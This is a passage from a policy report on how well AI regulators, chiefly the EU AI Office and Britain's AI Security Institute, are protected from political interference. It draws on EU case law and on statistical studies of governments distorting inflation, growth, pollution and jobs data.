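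The AI Office's superiors can also overrule it. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that the office investigates and drafts, but the Commission issues the binding decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes the AI Office as adopting decisions and imposing fines for some AI systems. But it did not change the Act's definition of "AI Office", which still means the Commission.

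Under its founding decision, the office must investigate infringements and also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI" and the EU's competitiveness. These tasks may conflict, since a commissioner could cite the second when asking staff to be lenient with a promising European company.

Funding is another source of control. The founding decision staffed the office largely by moving people within DG CNECT. The 2026 amendment promises it "adequate resources" but leaves the normal budget procedure unchanged, so the office has no guaranteed sum. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

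### The Commission's own independence

The Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids commissioners from taking instructions from any government. A national leader who wanted to protect a domestic AI company could not lawfully order the Commission to ignore an incident report. The leader could still apply pressure, because governments nominate commissioners and decide whether to renominate them.

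This rule does not protect an AI Office official whose findings embarrass the Commission itself, because the commissioners are that official's political superiors. The commissioners' own jobs are also insecure, since the Commission's president can require any of them to resign.

The European Parliament can remove the whole College of Commissioners by a vote of censure. The motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must come from more than half of all members. If all 720 members voted, it would need 480. In July 2025, a motion against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission failed by 360 votes to 175. Parliament came closer to removing a Commission in 1999, when Jacques Santer's Commission resigned after a highly critical report on mismanagement, before members could vote it out.

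Censure is too drastic for most disputes about AI reports, since few members would remove 27 commissioners over one suppressed incident. Parliament also has more proportionate tools, such as questioning commissioners and setting up committees of inquiry. To use any of these powers, however, members would first have to learn of the incident, and the AI Act does not entitle Parliament to see developers' incident reports.

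### What the Commission receives and may do

The main reporting duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The table sets out the relevant articles. The AI Board, in the last column, has one representative from each member state.

| Article | Duty or power | Who else learns of it |
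|---|---|---|
| 55 | Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" | National authorities, "as appropriate" |
| 90 | A scientific panel may alert the office to a risk | The AI Board, before the Commission acts on the alert |
| 91 | The Commission may demand documents and information | The AI Board, at least if an alert prompted the demand |
| 92 | The office may evaluate a model, using outside experts if the Commission appoints them | The AI Board, which the office consults first |
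| 93 | The Commission may require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The AI Board, at least if an alert prompted the measure |
| 101 | The Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The AI Board, "as appropriate" |

Developers must report, but the Commission only "may" respond, so it could read a report of a serious incident and do nothing without breaching any article in the table.

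The EU's definition of a serious incident is more useful for checking governments than the American definitions. It covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A public body's unlawful use of AI to monitor its opponents could therefore count even if it killed nobody and cost very little. But as with the American reporting rules, the developer may never learn of such use.

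Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to compel developers to cooperate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code and all the access the developer's employees have. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage.

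The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logs of what evaluators do. This stops the company from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them. But it also removes an outside record that could later show whether the Commission had found a dangerous ability and not disclosed it.

Outside experts who carry out evaluations have some protection against being dismissed for an unwelcome finding. The regulation lists three grounds for ending an appointment: serious doubt about the expert's independence, poor security, and clear proof from the developer that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. However, the tests of independence cover only ties to AI companies, and the Commission, which chooses the experts, could decline to reappoint a critic.

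### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel is the closest thing in the AI Act to an outside voice on frontier models. It has 60 members, according to the European Commission, which selected them. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires an alert to have the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, which means 31 votes if every seat is filled. By contrast, a dissenting member of an American commission could warn a legislator alone.

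The majority rule makes an alert hard to dismiss as one person's opinion, but the panel depends on the Commission for most of its evidence. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission may refuse.

The European Commission's *Article 90* also contains no duty for the Commission to tell the AI Board about an alert that it ignores, although the Commission must inform the Board before it uses its powers in response to one. The Board has a separate task of gathering member states' views on alerts, so its members would probably hear of most of them. A rule that every alert goes to the Board on the day it is issued would remove the doubt.

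### Confidentiality and publication

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and "public and national security interests". They must also delete data as soon as they no longer need it. This is sensible for stolen-weight reports or instructions for an attack, but it could destroy the evidence of a decision to do nothing. The Commission normally has five years to fine a developer, so a new College could take up a case that the last one dropped, provided that the file still exists.

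Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the "disclosure failures" in Article 78 and argues for access on confidential but enforceable terms. Article 78 does leave room for this. Authorities can still warn one another, and the Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable agreements, though none of these exchanges is automatic.

The 2026 amendment requires more openness about AI systems than the Act requires about the models they run on. When a company builds a system, such as a chatbot, on its own model, the Commission must publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments, including the names of the parties. It must also promptly pass serious-incident reports about high-risk systems of this type to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. Neither the European Commission's *Article 101* nor the July 2026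 procedural regulation requires the Commission to publish fines on model developers. Extending the duties for systems to models would be a small change to the law and would send frontier incident reports to a second authority.

Journalists and researchers can ask for documents under the EU's 2001 access law. Novelli and colleagues warn that the law's exceptions, especially the one for commercial interests, could hide much of the AI Office's work. Courts can overrule a refusal, but slowly. In 2022, a *New York Times* journalist asked for von der Leyen's text messages with the head of Pfizer, and the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal in May 2025.

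### The national-security exclusion

The AI Act does not cover AI systems that companies or governments market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service built a surveillance tool on a frontier model, nobody would have to assess the tool or report its failures under the Act. Because the exemption covers only systems used exclusively for these purposes, it would not apply to police use of the same tool to investigate ordinary crime.

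The exclusion refers to systems rather than models, so a developer that sells a model commercially seems to keep its duties for that model, including testing for dangerous abilities, even if an army also buys it. The Commission could then learn what the model can do, but not how the army uses it.

The AI Office might never learn of a model that a company supplies only to a security service, which is the kind of model that matters most in Forethought's coup scenarios. The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the developer placing them on the EU market, and the definition leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before that point.

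The legal reason for the gap is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Act could not easily have put the Commission in charge of their secret services. National parliaments could fill the gap by giving their intelligence committees a right to the test results.

### National authorities and data protection

National authorities supervise most high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 70 of the Act requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it sets no rules on who appoints their heads or when a government may dismiss them. Member states were also slow to name these bodies. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

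The Act is much stricter when the state uses high-risk AI in policing, migration, the courts or elections. For these uses, governments must appoint their data protection authority, or another body with equivalent independence, as the regulator. The requirements for these systems will apply from December 2027. The European Data Protection Supervisor, not the AI Office, oversees AI systems used by EU institutions.

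The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives data protection authorities "complete independence". They may not take instructions from anyone, and they choose their own staff and have a separate public budget. Their members serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job.

The drafters thus accepted that a body supervising the state's use of AI needs protection from the state. They gave the AI Office no similar protection from the Commission, perhaps because they expected it to supervise companies.

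### Commission v Germany and Commission v Hungary

In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, decided in 2010), the Court of Justice explained what complete independence means. Germany's federal states supervised the offices that checked how private companies handled personal data. Germany argued that the offices needed independence only from those companies, and that government oversight merely kept them within the law.

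The Court disagreed, reasoning that a state government might have its own interest in a company's data because it was a business partner, wanted the data for tax or police work, or hoped to protect a large local employer. A government could have the same three motives towards an AI developer. The Court also held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to break the rule, since officials might adjust their decisions in advance to please the government. It called this "prior compliance", and the official in the theory section who stays silent to keep a job is an example.

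Germany also argued that democracy requires officials to answer to an elected government. The Court replied that parliaments could still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require regular reports, and that courts could review its decisions. The US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view of accountability in *Trump v. Slaughter*, reasoning that voters' control over officials depends on the president's power to remove them.

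A 2012 case against Austria is closer to the AI Office's situation. The data protection authority's managing member was an official of the Federal Chancellery, its office was part of the Chancellery, and the chancellor had a right to know about all its work. The Court found that the authority was not independent enough, even though the law protected it from instructions.

*Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12, decided in 2014) concerned the removal of a regulator. András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. Hungary then replaced the post with a new authority and ended his term at the end of 2011, almost three years early. The government said it had reorganised the system rather than dismissed anybody.

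The Court accepted that a country may change its institutions, but held that Hungary should have let Jóri finish the term. If a government could end a term early whenever it reorganised, the threat alone might lead regulators to comply with its wishes in advance. In 2016 the Court applied similar reasoning to Spain, which had removed two telecoms regulators when it merged their agency into a larger one. A government can often avoid ordinary for-cause protection by abolishing the job, and these rulings address that weakness.

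These rulings have limits, though. The judgment against Hungary came more than two years after Jóri lost the post and only months before the term would have ended. The rulings also rest on specific laws about data protection and telecoms. Article 70 of the AI Act lacks the word "complete" and has no dismissal rule, so the head of a national AI authority could not be sure of the same protection.

The Commission brought the cases against Germany, Austria and Hungary and persuaded the Court to adopt a test of independence. The Commission's own AI Office would almost certainly fail that test if it applied.

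### Proposals for a separate agency

In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final Act kept the function in the Commission. Novelli and colleagues later revived the idea of an agency, using the European Medicines Agency and the European Food Safety Authority as models. They argue that an agency would be less bound by the Commission's political agenda and could have a clearer mission.

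The same paper gives several objections to a separate agency. The agency might lose touch with the departments that enforce other digital laws, or define its remit narrowly to reduce its workload. Its policy could drift from the Commission's, with nobody clearly answerable to voters. The paper also cites research showing that EU agencies mostly deal with their "parent" department in the Commission, which suggests that both the drift and the agency's independence may be modest.

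EU law limits how much discretion an AI agency could have. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has restricted the transfer of broad discretionary powers to outside bodies. It relaxed this restriction somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain trades under tightly defined conditions. An AI agency with broad discretion to withdraw models from the market would probably face a legal challenge.

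This is less of an obstacle for AI reports than for enforcement. An agency could receive incident reports, evaluate models and publish its conclusions, while the Commission kept the power to fine companies or restrict models. The EU already regulates medicines in roughly this way. The European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and publishes its assessment, and the Commission decides whether to authorise it.

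The EU could also protect the AI Office without moving it out of the Commission. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, is part of the Commission, but the law forbids its director-general to take instructions about investigations from any government or EU institution. The director-general serves a single seven-year term and can take the Commission to court over a threat to the office's independence. Similar rules for the AI Office's evaluations would cost little and avoid most of the *Meroni* problem.

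The best reason to keep enforcement in the Commission is its strength against large companies. It has decades of experience in competition cases, can use several digital laws together, and has the political weight to stand up to a foreign government that defends its companies. A small new agency might be independent of the commissioners and still struggle to obtain a model from an unwilling developer. Moving only assessment to a separate agency would preserve most of this strength, as long as the agency could ask the Commission to compel access and could publish any refusal.

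### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, including some that companies have not yet released. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under a minister. No statute establishes it, defines its duties or protects its head, and it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

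British courts generally treat an official's decision as the minister's own, a principle that dates from the *Carltona* case of 1943. A minister could therefore tell the institute which risks to study, or decline to publish a result. The government could also merge or close the institute without asking Parliament to change any law.

Staff at the AI Security Institute have the ordinary protections of civil servants. The law requires departments to recruit them on merit, which makes it harder for a minister to fill the institute with allies. The Civil Service Code forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts or knowingly mislead Parliament, but it also forbids them to disclose official information without authority. So a tester could properly refuse to change a result and still have to keep it secret.

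The Freedom of Information Act gives outsiders the right to request the institute's documents. The Act's exemptions cover national security, commercial interests and information companies supplied in confidence, so the most important test results would often stay private.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a planned AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body and make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Parliament had not passed such a law by December 2026. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, proposed an AI Authority in a private member's bill, which also did not become law.

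Arm's-length status would help only if it limited ministers' control, because ministers often appoint such bodies' boards and set their budgets. Britain has two better precedents. The Office for Budget Responsibility must publish economic forecasts at least twice a year, and the Treasury needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its leading members. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the transport department, but its investigators may not take instructions about their inquiries. A short statute could give the AI Security Institute the same freedom over its tests and require it to send the results to a parliamentary committee, even if it stayed inside its government department.

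## Statistical studies: political control and the honesty of official information

No large dataset on AI regulators exists, as the first government testing centres opened only in 2023 and most reports from developers are confidential. Economists have studied a similar problem in fields such as inflation, economic growth and air pollution, where officials produce a figure, political leaders would prefer a more favourable one, and a second source exists for comparison. Other researchers score the laws that protect regulators and central bankers, then test whether better-protected bodies behave differently. There is fairly strong evidence that leaders distort official information when they control it, and weaker evidence that legal protection stops them.

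### Argentina's inflation figures

In January 2007 Argentina's government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. Annual inflation had passed 12% the year before, and subsidies and price controls had failed to contain it. Officials had already tried to identify the shops that INDEC sampled, according to Cavallo's *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021).

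*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) checked the official figures against supermarket prices that software recorded from the web every day between October 2007 and March 2011. The data covered five Latin American countries, with about 20,000 products per retailer. Cavallo averaged the price changes within each category, combined the categories using official weights where the data allowed, and compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods.

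In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00% in the online index and 3.19% in the official index. In Venezuela, it was 27.43% in the online index and 29.38% in the official one. In Argentina, it was 20.14% in the online index but only 8.38% in the official one. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%.

Cavallo then looked for innocent explanations. Prices at a second supermarket with richer customers produced similar results, as did an index of goods under price controls. The price of a basket of 45 basic foods, matched to the one INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, rose by 91% online and 31% in the official data. The corrected prices raised the estimated poverty rate from 9.9% to 25.9%.

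The false figures still rose and fell with the real ones. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of the inflation observed online each day. He suspects that somebody changed the total at the end, when only a handful of people see it. At an AI testing body, engineers could likewise record accurate scores and a superior could then soften the summary. Readers who checked only whether the summaries responded to events would not notice, so outsiders need access to the original results.

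Argentina's government also acted against other sources. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened prison if they kept publishing their own estimates. Most of them stopped. Seven provinces, which depended on federal money, announced they would stop publishing theirs. Cavallo's data collection continued because a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it remotely.

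This is one episode, and the government dismissed staff, took over the institute and threatened its critics within a few years, so nobody can separate the effect of the dismissals from that of the other actions. Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela also faced few institutional checks, yet its price figures for these years were about right, so weak checks do not always lead to false figures.

### Growth figures in autocracies

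Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their brightness at night. Richer places generally use more light, and a government cannot easily fake the satellite measurements. The study covered 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to a summary of the same title from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

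Martinez estimated how much reported GDP rises for each 1% rise in brightness, and compared democracies with autocracies. This comparison does not require lights to measure growth accurately in any one country. The rise in reported GDP was larger in autocracies, even after allowing for differences in economic structure and level of development. The main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. Over ten years, true growth of 22% would be reported as 31%.

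The gap was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. In an early draft that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) quoted, Martinez found less overstatement where the legislature, central bank or courts were independent.

*Lost in Translation?*, a review of the field, criticises economists for relying on older, coarser satellite data on these lights, particularly when they study small areas. Martinez also used the older data, but averaged it over whole countries, where coarse resolution matters less.

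A larger problem with applying the study to AI is that it compares entire political systems. The United States would count as a democracy whether or not its president could dismiss the head of an AI testing centre. Martinez's results suggest that checks on rulers improve official information, but they cannot show how much a single rule about dismissal contributes.

### Chinese pollution readings before and after automation

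China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005. Those leaders also controlled the people who measured the air, so they had both a reason and an opportunity to report it as cleaner than it was. The government later introduced automatic monitors that sent readings without a local official recording them.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after each city's switch to automatic monitoring. Cities switched on different days, and there was no reason for real pollution to jump on exactly those days. Across 654 such comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10, fine particles people can inhale, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the old ones had understated PM10 by about a quarter.

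Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased. People had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they believed the old figures. The public could likewise take too few precautions against AI if it hears nothing about serious incidents.

Officials kept cheating after monitoring was automated. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes local officials spraying water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings became implausibly low.

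The central government responded by taking nearly all the stations it oversaw away from the cities. In 2016 it handed them to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. It gave each firm stations in several provinces so that the firms would be less likely to form close ties with local officials.

Cities found another way to influence the firms. They also buy monitoring equipment and services for other sites, such as industrial zones, and could offer this work to the firm that ran their national stations. Fisman and his co-authors compared each city's contracts with its own monitoring firm against its contracts with the other five firms, before and after the reform. The chance that a city gave its own monitoring firm a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The effect appeared only in cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

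After these contracts, reported concentrations of PM2.5, an even finer kind of particle, fell by 6%, while satellite estimates did not change, according to a 2026 presentation of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*. Penalties for air pollution also became less common for factories within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with those farther away. The researchers roughly calculate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed such contracts.

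These results are less certain than those on automation, because cities chose when to sign contracts and satellite estimates of particles are much less precise than ground readings. But the timing, the leaders' ages and the drop in penalties all fit the same explanation, so the argument does not depend on any single comparison.

AI testers that look independent on paper could have a similar conflict of interest. Suppose Congress chose and paid an outside laboratory to test a model that a federal department uses. If the laboratory earned most of its income from that department, it would still have a reason to keep the department happy. A rule against the laboratory having other contracts with the department would help, but Fisman and his co-authors suspect that a similar rule might have discouraged Chinese firms from bidding at all. Because there are few qualified AI testers, losing bidders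 could be a serious drawback.

### Strategic monitoring in the United States

Local governments in democracies also seem to manage what monitors record. For years, many American air monitors took a reading only once every six days, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other days. Cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some cities helped time pollution reductions to the schedule.

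Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for pollution monitors that went offline when pollution was likely to be high. They started with a Jersey City monitor that people suspected had been switched off during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. It collected 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that behaved similarly. This pattern is suspicious but does not prove that anyone ordered a shutdown.

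Local governments in Chinese cities have instead exploited the location of monitoring stations by concentrating their clean-up efforts around them, according to research by Yang and colleagues summarised in *Under the Spotlight*. The readings are accurate but make the city as a whole look cleaner than it is. An AI developer or agency that knows exactly which tests an evaluator will run, and when, could prepare for them in much the same way.

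### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Most of these studies rely on events that researchers did not control, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. A plant could choose its auditor, pay a low fee and hire a different auditor the next year if it disliked the result.

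The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants over two years. For a randomly selected half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported many plants' emissions as just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

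This experiment varied auditors' independence from firms but not from politicians. The same state regulator received the reports in both groups, and the experiment did not test what would happen if a minister wanted a particular plant to pass. It is therefore more relevant to the design of the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations, which AI companies would choose and hire, than to whether a president should be able to dismiss an under secretary.

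Duflo and colleagues also introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses all at once, and each may have mattered. In China's reform, the central government also chose and paid the monitors, but cities remained free to reward them in other ways. Repeat measurements may be the most useful of the Gujarat changes for AI, because they can expose a false result whatever the reason for it.

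### Legal protection and independence in practice

None of the studies above tests a law that protects officials. Evidence on such laws comes mainly from comparisons between agencies, and the most relevant is Hanretty and Koop's study of Western European regulators. They collected data on the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies and used turnover to estimate how independent each agency was in practice.

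The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. A relationship appeared only after controlling for other factors, such as the rule of law and the number of veto players. One possible reason is that, as Gilardi found, legal protection is strongest in countries with few veto players, which would hide its benefit in a simple comparison.

After these adjustments, a one-standard-deviation rise in formal independence (roughly, a move from an average agency to a well-protected one) raised actual independence by about 0.2 points, a modest gain given that agencies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.82. A similar improvement in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. Hanretty and Koop calculated that Greece's financial regulator would need one of the strongest statutes in Europe and a rule of law like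 Norway's to become as independent as Germany's.

The result is also somewhat fragile. When Hanretty and Koop widened the window after a change of government from six months to nine or twelve, the link with formal independence fell just short of the loosest usual standard of statistical significance.

Their index also does not cleanly test dismissal rules. Its weights come from their earlier study of 175 agencies, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*. The item on whether a government can dismiss the agency head has a weight of 0.58, compared with 1.52 for whether the head may hold another public post. They dropped the item on reporting to the legislature because it did not fit the scale, so the index does not cover a duty to inform legislators, which could matter a great deal for AI reports.

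Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads who had served at least 12 years to check whether long tenure reflected obedience, and found little sign that it did. The longest-serving head, at Sweden's environmental agency, had successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. This is reassuring about Western Europe, but in a country where leaders punish dissent, the heads who stay that long might be more obedient.

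In the case histories, governments seldom needed to dismiss anyone. Most agency heads who lost political support resigned before being dismissed, and when governments replaced a head for political reasons, they most often did so by not reappointing them. Portugal did not reappoint the head of its competition authority after he or she clashed with ministers over tough action against former state companies. For-cause protection would not have prevented this. A single long term without reappointment would at least remove the incentive to please ministers to win a second term.

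### Central banks

Gilardi and Maggetti note that researchers first scored formal independence in central banks. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries for the years 1950 to 1989. Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries, but not in developing ones.

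They therefore also counted how often each bank changed its governor. In developing countries, where practice often differed from the law, this measure predicted inflation better than legal independence did. Argentina had the highest turnover, at 0.93 changes a year, so a typical governor lasted about 13 months.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) studied 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Countries with more independent banks did not have visibly lower growth or higher unemployment. These results helped persuade many governments to give their central banks independence.

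Later researchers questioned whether central bank independence was the cause of low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and stable prices. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) followed countries before and after they changed their central bank laws. Reform reduced inflation most where politicians faced moderate constraints. It did little where constraints were strong, because policy was already fairly good, or where they were very weak, because rulers could ignore the new law.

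Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies and found that researchers and journals had favoured results showing a benefit, but a real effect remained after they corrected for this. Legal independence probably reduces inflation, but by less than the early charts suggested and not everywhere.

Leaders can also influence a protected official without dismissing anyone. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2024) counted meetings and calls between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, using archival records. To help distinguish pressure from ordinary contact, he used Richard Nixon's campaign to make the chairman, Arthur Burns, loosen policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel found that such pressure raised prices persistently without improving the economy. The estimate depends heavily on one president, but Nixon's pressure appears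 to have worked even though Burns was legally protected from dismissal.

### Which way the cause runs

Bad results can cause political interference as well as follow from it. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, found in data on 137 countries that high inflation makes a governor's replacement more likely. A chart of turnover against inflation therefore reflects both effects and may exaggerate the damage that turnover does. Argentina's government likewise took over INDEC after inflation had become embarrassing.

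The same would happen with AI. A president has little reason to interfere with a testing centre that has found nothing. If researchers later compared centres, they might find more serious incidents at those that had lost their directors, even if the dismissals had caused none of them.

Countries that value honest government may, for that reason, both pass laws protecting officials and publish honest figures. If so, copying the law elsewhere would achieve less than the comparison implies. The Gujarat experiment avoids these problems by random assignment, and the Chinese automation study largely avoids them by looking at the days around each switch. Neither tested protection from dismissal, and governments are unlikely to let researchers assign it at random.

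### How AI risk differs from prices and pollution

Shoppers can check prices for themselves. People in Argentina knew from their own bills that inflation was above 8%, and Cavallo could measure the gap between official and actual inflation. An assessment of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is harder to check because it forecasts a rare event. Honest experts may disagree about the risk, and the event may never happen even if the risk was high. A leader who wants a reassuring answer may therefore be able to get one without falsifying anything, by choosing the more optimistic expert.

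Serious AI incidents are also too rare for the usual statistics. If one occurs in 20% of years, as assumed in the theory section, a body that would publish 90% of them has a 14% chance of publishing nothing for ten years, and one that would publish only 20% has a 66% chance. Ten years without a published incident would therefore not settle which kind of body it was. Argentina published a new inflation figure every month, so a pattern emerged much sooner.

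Some AI information is easier to check. A score on a fixed test is closer to a pollution reading, because a second team with the same model and method should get a similar number. A count of the reports received in a month is also closer to a pollution reading. Lessons from statistics offices and air monitoring apply well to these measures, but much less well to a judgment that a model is too dangerous to release.

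### What automatic measurement and outside data can replace

Automatic measurement and outside data can partly substitute for a regulator's independence, mainly when someone other than the developer and the government can see the facts.

| What leaders might want to hide | Possible check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A bad test score for a released model | Other researchers repeat the test | Tests that need secret methods or the model's weights |
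| The fact that a developer filed a report | A log that records every filing automatically | Incidents the developer never reported |
| An attack on another company | The victim publishes its own account | Causes recorded only in the developer's logs |
| Loss of control inside a company | Employees speak out | Most cases, if employees stay silent |
| A warning about an unreleased model | A second body receives the same evidence | Dangers that the evidence does not cover |

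The benefit depends on how much outsiders can discover. In the theory section's invented example, a dissenting commissioner who revealed half of the hidden incidents cut the chance that a quiet year hid an incident from about 17% to 9%. Outsiders who discovered half of them would have the same effect. If they discovered only a tenth, as seems more likely for incidents inside a company, the chance would fall only to about 15%.

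Automation works best where it removes the step at which an official could interfere. A portal that sent each AI incident report to the regulator, legislators and state attorneys general at the same time would remove that step, roughly as automatic monitors did for PM10 readings.

People must still choose what the system records and maintain it. Cotton in a sampler can corrupt the readings of even an excellent sensor, and a developer can corrupt the data in an excellent portal by classifying a serious incident as minor. Unannounced tests, repeat measurements by a second team and limits on testers' other contracts would make such cheating harder. These safeguards would require funding and access to models, and a hostile government may be able to withdraw both.

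Outside data also needs protection from the government. Argentina's private economists were independent of INDEC but still subject to the courts and tax authorities, and the government could silence most of them. Researchers in another country, or several groups with different sources of funding, would be harder to stop. But they would usually need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and the government could classify the results of military tests. For models that only a company or an intelligence agency can see, the main check is still independent officials with a right to see the evidence.

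## US dismissals since 2025 and what the agencies did afterwards

Since January 2025, Donald Trump's administration has dismissed officials at several US bodies that produce information for the public or Congress. None of these bodies received frontier AI reports, but their actions afterwards provide a rough test of whether a dismissal makes the remaining officials publish less, publish later or use vaguer language.

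### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures employment and prices, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He claimed the figures were manipulated for political reasons but gave no evidence, according to AP's *Trump seeks to fire Bureau of Labor Statistics director* (2025).

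McEntarfer could hardly have rigged the estimates. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage BLS Commissioner Firing* notes that the commissioner has no role in producing them and sees them only shortly before release. The bureau did have weaknesses. Revell (2026), in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*, reported that the Labor Department's inspector general found it had released inflation and jobs data at improper times in 2024, though this was a problem with timing rather than false numbers.

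The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept publishing unfavorable figures after McEntarfer's dismissal. William Wiatrowski, a career official, became acting head (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*, 2025), and the next report showed just 22,000 new jobs (Mediaite, *Just 22,000 Jobs in August*, 2025). In August 2026 the bureau made its largest downward revisions since those that preceded the dismissal (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026). *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), released on 4 December, reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

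Publishing bad news does not prove that the official job figures are honest, since Argentina's false inflation figures also rose and fell with the real ones. A better test is to compare them with an outside source, such as the count of private-sector jobs published by ADP, a payroll company. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) found that growth was slowing in both series. This comparison would catch a large distortion but perhaps not a small one. It also cannot check the unemployment rate, which comes from a separate survey of households and fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026.

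McEntarfer's dismissal had made genuine good news harder to believe, and some observers suspected manipulation when the jobs and inflation figures for January 2026 were better than expected. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Trust in Numbers* found no evidence of it, and McEntarfer also rejected the idea.

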